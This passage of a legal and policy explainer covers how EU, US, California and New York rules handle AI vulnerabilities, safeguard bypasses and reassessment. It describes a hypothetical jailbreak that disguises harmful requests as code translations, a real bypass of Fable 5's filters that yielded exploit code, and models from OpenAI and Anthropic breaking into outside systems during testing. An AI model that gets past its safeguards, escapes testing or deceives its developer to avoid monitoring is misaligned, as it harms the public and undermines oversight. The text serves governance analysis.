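ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* describes an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a malicious actor is known to be exploiting currently. The Act's definition is wider because it covers any vulnerability for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. An attack that ended last month should therefore count, but a demonstration by a well-meaning tester does not.

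The reporting duty doesn't require manufacturers to fix anything. From December 2027, they must also address vulnerabilities through security updates, tell whoever maintains a faulty component, and share any fix with them. Linklaters, another law firm, notes that under the Commission's draft guidance, products sold before that date will be subject to the main rules only if somebody substantially modifies them.

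### Must anyone report a serious flaw that nobody has exploited?

The Cyber Resilience Act does not require companies to notify authorities of a vulnerability that is not known to have been exploited. The AI Act's rules on serious incidents generally don't require it either, because they depend on a harmful result. However, EU law does not necessarily leave such flaws to a company's internal procedures.

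For high-risk systems, that conclusion is wrong in the long run. A system can "present a risk" under Articles 20 and 26 because of what it might do. The payslip flaw could reveal the address of somebody hiding from a violent partner, which is hard to call acceptable for a system that reads payslips. The software company would have to tell the authority as soon as it became aware of the risk, and the office would have a separate duty to do so.

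A system with an unacceptable risk will usually also be non-compliant, because Article 9 requires the residual risk to be acceptable. If a system did meet every requirement, the company could argue that it had nothing to report. The wording of Article 20 gives that argument some support, because it requires the company to describe "the nature of the non-compliance".

A large gap remains even so:

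- Articles 20 and 26 don't apply yet, and may not apply to the present benefits assistant until 2030.
- They will never cover systems outside the high-risk group, which probably includes the housing office's document search.
- Somebody has to judge that the risk is unreasonable, and the people judging may have reasons to play it down.
- Neither article requires anyone to warn the applicants whose files are exposed.

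In December 2026, if no attacker has exploited the payslip flaw, neither EU law requires anyone to report it outside the two organisations. The office's data-protection duties, contract and own policy still apply.

The reporting rules also give manufacturers an incentive not to look for attacks. A manufacturer has 24 hours to report an attack after becoming aware of it, so one that never searches its logs is less likely to have to report. A deployer can counter this by searching its own logs, sending the manufacturer what it finds, and recording when it sent the message.

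### Does a security fix need fresh approval?

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, and a repair can count as a substantial modification.

The definition of a substantial modification includes any unforeseen change that affects compliance or the intended purpose. Read literally, this would include a patch that makes an insecure system secure, since the patch affects compliance. Schnurr cites the Commission's guide to EU product rules, which treats software updates and repairs as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. As a rule of thumb, a modification is substantial if it creates a new hazard or raises risk beyond what the original assessment covered, so a patch that only removes a risk should not count as substantial.

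The Cyber Resilience Act has a very similar definition. According to Schnurr, the test in the Commission's draft guidance on that Act is whether an update opens new routes for attack or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The Cybersecurity Coalition, which commented on the draft, welcomed the final version, saying it reduced the risk of routine security fixes bringing disproportionate burdens. When Schnurr wrote in June 2026, the AI Act had no equivalent guidance.

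Repairs to AI systems are often less clear-cut than ordinary patches. Schnurr suggests that the future guidance should list the kinds of change that can alter a system's risks, such as retraining, unlearning, new filters and revised system prompts. These are also the usual remedies for flaws in a model. The judgements below apply the rule of thumb to repairs from earlier sections.

| Repair | Is it likely to be substantial? | Why |
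|---|---|---|
| Installing a corrected file converter | No | It restores what the assessment already assumed |
| Limiting the assistant to one open case | Probably not | It reduces the risk and keeps the same purpose |
| Adding a filter for hidden instructions | Possibly | It may wrongly flag some groups' documents more than others' |
| Training a backdoor out of a model | Often | The model may become less accurate or less safe, as happened with the CROW method |
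| Replacing the model with a newer one | Often, unless the provider planned for it | Accuracy and behaviour can change throughout the system |

A provider can reduce later work by describing likely security repairs in the original assessment, with limits on how much each may change the system's accuracy. If a repair is substantial, the provider doesn't have to retest the parts of the system that the repair doesn't affect.

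Under the Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties, so deployers that make repairs themselves risk taking on those duties. If the benefits office's own technicians replace the model, the office may have to carry out the conformity assessment. Narrowing the system's permissions is much less likely to make the office a provider.

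A repair to one system can also affect others that nobody has changed. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and others use the score to advise on anaesthesia and set alarms. An update can improve the first system but give the others inputs outside the range their makers tested. Whoever repairs the first system should tell the people responsible for the others.

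The transitional rule creates a worse problem for systems already on the market. These systems stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, so a provider that redesigns an old system to remove a flaw could become subject to all of those rules, while one that leaves the flaw in place does not. Regulators could largely solve this by confirming that a redesign that only improves security isn't a significant change under the transitional rule.

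### United States

The US federal rules discussed here cover narrower groups. Agencies and the White House can replace some of them without a new law, so anyone relying on the dates below should check for a later version.

Federal civilian agencies must fix the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities by the date listed for each one. Binding Operational Directive 22-01, which CISA issued in November 2021, set a default of two weeks for recent flaws and allowed shorter deadlines for grave risks. Agencies had three days to deal with the MONAI Label flaw. The directive doesn't bind cities or companies, and it wouldn't cover the payslip attack because that attack has no CVE number.

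The White House Office of Management and Budget set rules for federal agencies' own use of AI in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. The rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must assess a system's impact before deployment, update the assessment periodically and keep monitoring the system, and someone must accept the risk. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not follow them unless it has a waiver. The memorandum sets no deadline for redoing the assessment when a vulnerability is found after deployment, so each agency needs its own trigger for reassessment.

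Medical devices have stricter rules. Since 29 March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required companies seeking approval for an internet-capable device to have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale and to supply a software bill of materials. They must fix unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle, and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. The section mostly does not apply to older devices until their makers submit a new application.

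The US device rules also cover some flaws that nobody has exploited. A manufacturer that corrects a device to reduce a risk to health normally has 10 working days from starting the correction to report it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In guidance from 2016, the FDA said it did not intend to enforce this for a cybersecurity flaw if the manufacturer:

- knew of no deaths or serious harm from the flaw;
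- told customers about it within 30 days;
- fixed it within 60 days;
- belonged to a group that shares information about such flaws.

This gives companies more reason to act quickly and warn their customers than the EU's reporting rules do. The FDA also generally doesn't ask for a new application when a software change strengthens security and has no other effect on the device.

### The deadlines for one flaw

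The table shows how the EU rules apply to the payslip flaw, assuming the software company installed the assistant on the office's own servers. "Not yet" means that a rule will apply from 2 December 2027 to a system that first goes on the market on or after that date. For the present assistant, the rule will apply from the first significant change to its design after that date, or from 2 August 2030 at the latest.

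| Duty | Who | Deadline | In force since | Does it apply if nobody has exploited the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report a personal data breach (GDPR) | Benefits office | 72 hours after becoming aware | 25 May 2018 | No |
| Report an actively exploited vulnerability (Cyber Resilience Act) | Software company | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix | 11 September 2026 | No |
| Tell affected users about an exploited flaw (Cyber Resilience Act) | Software company | None fixed | 11 September 2026 | No |
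| Correct a system that breaks the requirements, and tell deployers (AI Act, Article 20) | Software company | Immediately | Not yet | Yes |
| Tell the authority that the system presents a risk (Article 20) | Software company | Immediately | Not yet | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable |
| Tell the provider and the authority, and suspend use (Article 26) | Benefits office | Without undue delay | Not yet | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable |
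| Update the fundamental rights assessment (Article 27) | Benefits office | None fixed | Not yet | Yes |
| Report a serious incident (Article 73) | Software company | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2 August 2026 on paper; in practice, not yet | Probably not |

All the duties already in force depend on whether anyone has exploited the flaw. The office and the company should therefore start searching the logs on the first day and record when they find convincing evidence of an attack, because the 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines run from then.

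## Rules for developers of the most capable models

The software company that built the housing assistant rents its model from an AI developer. If that model is among the most capable in the world, its developer has separate duties under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, including assessing and reducing systemic risks. These are large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities, such as the risk that a model enables a major cyberattack. The duties began in August 2025, well before the rules for high-risk systems.

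The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as one way to fulfil these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Code is voluntary and that developers can show compliance by other means. The institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the full text of the relevant part. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. But the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the drafters cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass that threshold within a few years.

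### The Code as a set of triggers

The Code uses two documents. A Model Report covers one model and explains why its risks are acceptable. A Framework describes how the company manages such risks across all its models. Both go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers.

| Measure | Trigger | What the developer must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | A planned release | Justify the risk, and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail | Before release |
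| 3.5 | Release | Monitor the model and give outside evaluators access | Until the model is withdrawn from sale |
| 7.6 | Reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification | Redo the assessment and update the Model Report | A "reasonable amount of time" |
| 1.3 | Reasonable grounds to doubt the Framework, for example because safeguards have become materially less effective | Review the Framework and the company's compliance with it | At least every 12 months |
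| 4.2 | The risk is unacceptable, or soon will be | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess | Before proceeding |
| 9.3 | A serious incident involving the model | Report to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

According to CSET, developers carry out the Code's risk process around major deployment decisions, such as a release or a significant update. Measure 7.6 also covers late findings, because one of its grounds for an update is any development suggesting that the original assessment is "materially inaccurate". This ground fits a flaw present since launch better than the ISO standards or the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification do.

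Serious incidents and near misses involving another company's similar model are also grounds for an update. Other developers that had signed the Code therefore had reason to recheck their own reports when OpenAI disclosed its models' escape in July 2026.

### Following one bypass through the measures

Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 June 2026 that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A filter blocks requests for help with attacks. Before release, testers tried 3,000 times to get past the filter and failed every time, which supports a success rate below 0.1%. The Model Report relies on this result. It also lists conditions that would invalidate the justification, including a single method getting more than 5% of a fixed set of harmful requests past the filter.

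On 5 October, an outside evaluator reports that requests disguised as translations of old program code get past the filter 38 times out of 100. The filter has not changed since June, so the weakness has existed for 126 days.

The evaluator could test the model because of Measure 3.5. Under this measure, a developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model on the market, unless the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The evaluators also get access to the version with the fewest safeguards and to any written reasoning the models produce. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing customers' data. It normally may not delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them.

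| Date | Event | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October | The evaluator reports the bypass, and the 30 business days begin | 3.5 |
| 7 October | The developer reproduces it and finds that the 5% condition has been met | 7.2 and 7.6 |
| 8 October | The developer limits security work to customers it has vetted and starts on a better filter | 4.2 |
| 15 October | A search of the logs shows that a criminal used the method in August to break into a bank | 9.3 |
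| 20 October | Last day for the initial incident report | 9.3 |
| 16 November | The developer's managers approve the updated Model Report; the evaluator may now publish | 7.6 and 3.5 |
| 17 November | Last day for the next incident report, if the incident is still unresolved | 9.3 |
| 23 November | Last day to give the AI Office the updated Model Report | 7.7 |

The break-in is a serious cybersecurity breach, so the developer must report it within five days of learning that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion of involvement is enough to require a report. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must include a root-cause analysis that covers how the attacker got round the safeguards. For other kinds of harm, the Code's deadlines for the initial report largely match those in Article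 73.

If nobody had used the bypass, no incident deadline would apply. The bypass might still count as a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A near miss is a reason to update the Model Report, but has no separate reporting deadline.

The developer can install the better filter before it finishes the new assessment. The Code requires the assessment to come first only when a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, and here the bypass triggered it. If the developer instead retrains the model in a way that materially changes the model's capabilities, the developer must assess the new version before releasing it.

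The Framework may also need a review. If the developer uses the same filter on four models, the finding casts doubt on all four. It also casts doubt on the testing process, which included 3,000 attempts but none that used this disguise.

### Where judgement enters

The decision was easy because 38% is far above the 5% set in the condition. A developer that had written "if safeguards prove seriously inadequate" could spend weeks arguing about whether they had. The Code requires developers to list conditions but doesn't require them to include numbers, so a vague report leads to fewer updates.

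A numerical threshold can also be misleading if it ignores repeated attempts. A method that works 4% of the time would not meet the 5% condition, but an attacker who can keep trying will probably succeed.

The phrase "reasonable amount of time" gives developers even more leeway. They have five business days to send the AI Office an updated report, but that period begins only when their own managers approve it. In the example, the Office may not receive the report until 49 days after the evaluator's email, and a week after the public could have read about the bypass. A developer that took three months would miss no fixed deadline, though the Office could argue that the delay was unreasonable. Developers could avoid that argument by committing in their Frameworks to a limit, such as 15 business days from reproducing a finding.

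The limit on delaying publication has an exception when disclosure would materially increase systemic risk. This exception makes sense for a bypass that the developer will fix soon. But some weaknesses in a model's learned behaviour have no complete fix, and a developer could use the exception to delay disclosing one for a very long time.

The developer publishes a summary of its updated report only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Code sets no deadline for telling customers, so the housing office would still depend on its contract to learn of a bypass.

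### Objections to frequent reporting

Google signed the Code in 2025 but warned about steps that slow approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went far beyond the Act. Reporting can also delay repairs, because the people who write the reports are often the ones who could be fixing the filter. A detailed report on a model's weaknesses would also be very useful to an attacker who stole the report.

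Under the Code, the AI Office must keep the reports confidential. Developers can remove sensitive details from anything they publish, and they don't have to repeat parts of an assessment that are still valid. A developer that is about to release a model can send a short interim report and take up to 15 more business days to finish the full one, if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. Smaller companies can give less detail.

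The word "materially" also means that developers don't have to report constantly. People keep finding small bypasses, and writing a full update for each would take a lot of time and give the AI Office little information. Prompt reports are easier to justify when a finding contradicts the reason for releasing the model. The developer then has to redo that part of the assessment anyway to decide whether it can keep selling the model, so sending the result to the Office adds little work.

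Developers must update the reports on their most capable models every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have stayed the same. A newly discovered vulnerability may not change any of these, so a developer could skip the scheduled update even though the report is wrong. The developer would then have to correct the report only because a separate rule requires an update when the report's justification is undermined.

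### Who has signed, and what the Commission can enforce

In August 2025, the European Commission (2025) listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Companies that haven't signed have the same legal duties but must show in some other way that they meet them.

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it can demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

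The first use of these powers concerns the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the inquiry on 14 October. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the Office's requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

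No formal investigation had opened by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that one could begin in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

### Does the research exemption cover these tests?

Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no case, because both companies were testing their models when the break-ins happened. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. On this view, an agent's escape during testing may violate other laws but not the AI Act.

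The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Code also covers development before release. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, although it is doubtful whether that phrase covers a test that reached the real world by accident.

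The exemption looks stronger for a research model that nobody can buy than for one already on sale. A developer would be unwise to rely on it for a weakness that its released models share. If an internal test shows that a public model's filter doesn't work, the justification in that model's report is wrong.

### What the companies' own frameworks require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a safety framework before the Code existed. These are company policies, which the companies can rewrite.

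Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It centres on Risk Reports, which version 3.0 promised every three to six months, and sets rules for publishing them and for outside review. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, has been able to request an outside review and must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's record of changes. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

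OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide. The same document includes "an ongoing commitment to reassess safeguards".

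OpenAI has since found that framework inadequate. In August 2026, after an unreleased model got into outside systems during internal cyber testing, the company paused its largest planned training run of one kind and began preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that the company had found potentially critical cybersecurity risks in its upcoming model, Astra. An event like this should prompt a Framework review under Measure 1.3.

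The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on safety cases for models that reach certain capability levels. The company can update a safety case after release in response to further testing or new ideas about threats.

| | Must a newly found weakness lead to reassessment? | Who decides? | Does the company publish the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The policy relies mainly on regular Risk Reports, so the next report should cover it | The company's leaders; a trust can request outside review | Yes, with some details removed |
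| OpenAI, April 2025 version | A general commitment to reassess safeguards | The company's leaders, on the advisory group's recommendation | Mainly when it releases a new model |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 version | Further testing can lead to a new safety case | Internal review councils | Mainly when it releases a new model |

The Code, which all three companies have signed, is more specific than any of these frameworks about what triggers a reassessment. Under the Code, much as under the frameworks, the company's own leaders judge whether the risk is acceptable, and outsiders see the reasoning later, if at all.

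### Anthropic's pause on new releases

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, postponing some launches, until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him explaining that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

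This decision was separate from the six-week delay in training, although CyberScoop's opening treats them as the same. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, explains that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident prompted that delay.

Measure 4.2 requires the release pause when a developer foresees that a risk will become unacceptable, but the pause applies only to new models. A company that finds its filters too weak for its next model should also ask whether they are strong enough for the models it already sells. Amodei's wording implies that they are, because less capable models need less protection. To check this, an outsider would need to know the standard each model must meet and how the current filters scored against it.

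The decision was also expensive, and Anthropic made it voluntarily. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators at every frontier developer. Without such laws, a company that pauses loses sales to one that searches less thoroughly for weaknesses.

### A bypass that took a model off the market

In June 2026, the US government itself acted on a bypass of an AI model's safeguards. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for selected partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

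On 12 June, the government banned foreign nationals from using either version. The administration feared hostile actors could bypass the safeguards, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone. The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again in late June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

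Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that a narrow bypass should not be grounds for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It says that requiring every company to recall models on those grounds would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because nobody can yet make a model that resists every bypass. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* gives the opposing case that Fable 5, the public version, might also be dangerous if people could easily get past its safeguards, because Anthropic itself had judged the version with fewer safeguards too dangerous for public release.

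The dispute is therefore about what the bypass made possible. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own comparisons, less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to the company, agreed that they were extremely strong.

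Anthropic's repair was a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests than before. That figure comes from testing the filter against the original attack, which is only the first step of a proper retest.

Under the Code, the outcome would have depended on what the developer wrote before release. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find narrow bypasses, so another narrow bypass would not contradict its reasoning. A universal bypass, which unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour, probably would contradict it. The government had published no such test for deciding when to act.

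Anthropic is now drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a bypass on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily someone could find or obtain the method.

A shared scale would make "materially" less a matter of opinion. But the fourth score changes with events, so a developer has to score a bypass again whenever its details spread. The hypothetical bypass would become more severe on the day the evaluator published it, even though the model had not changed.

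Fable 5's customers had no say in any of this, and lost access to the model on the day of the order. An office that depends on one model should identify and test a replacement in advance.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Developers choose what triggers an update to the framework, but they must describe those triggers in it.

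A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most types of incident that qualify involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A safeguard bypass that nobody has used is not a critical safety incident.

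SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that left "our filter blocks nearly all attacks" on its website after learning otherwise could be violating this ban, although the law protects statements made reasonably and in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, but New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Under the version that legislators passed in June 2025, developers would also have had to report a critical failure of technical controls that gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even before any harm occurred. A serious safeguard bypass could have met that test.

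The three sets of rules treat the invented bypass very differently.

| Rules | If nobody has used the bypass | If a criminal used it to break into one bank |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Update the Model Report in a reasonable time | Report within five days |
| SB 53 | No report to the state; the company's framework determines whether to reassess | No report unless the harm is catastrophic or someone is in imminent physical danger |
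| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident that qualifies |

A developer can meet the European and Californian requirements with one document. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample based mainly on the Code and partly on SB 53. A company that starts from the Code would have a written trigger for reassessing risk when a vulnerability is found after deployment, in every country where it sells the model. The state laws may not last in their present form, because politicians in Washington are still debating whether a federal law should override them.
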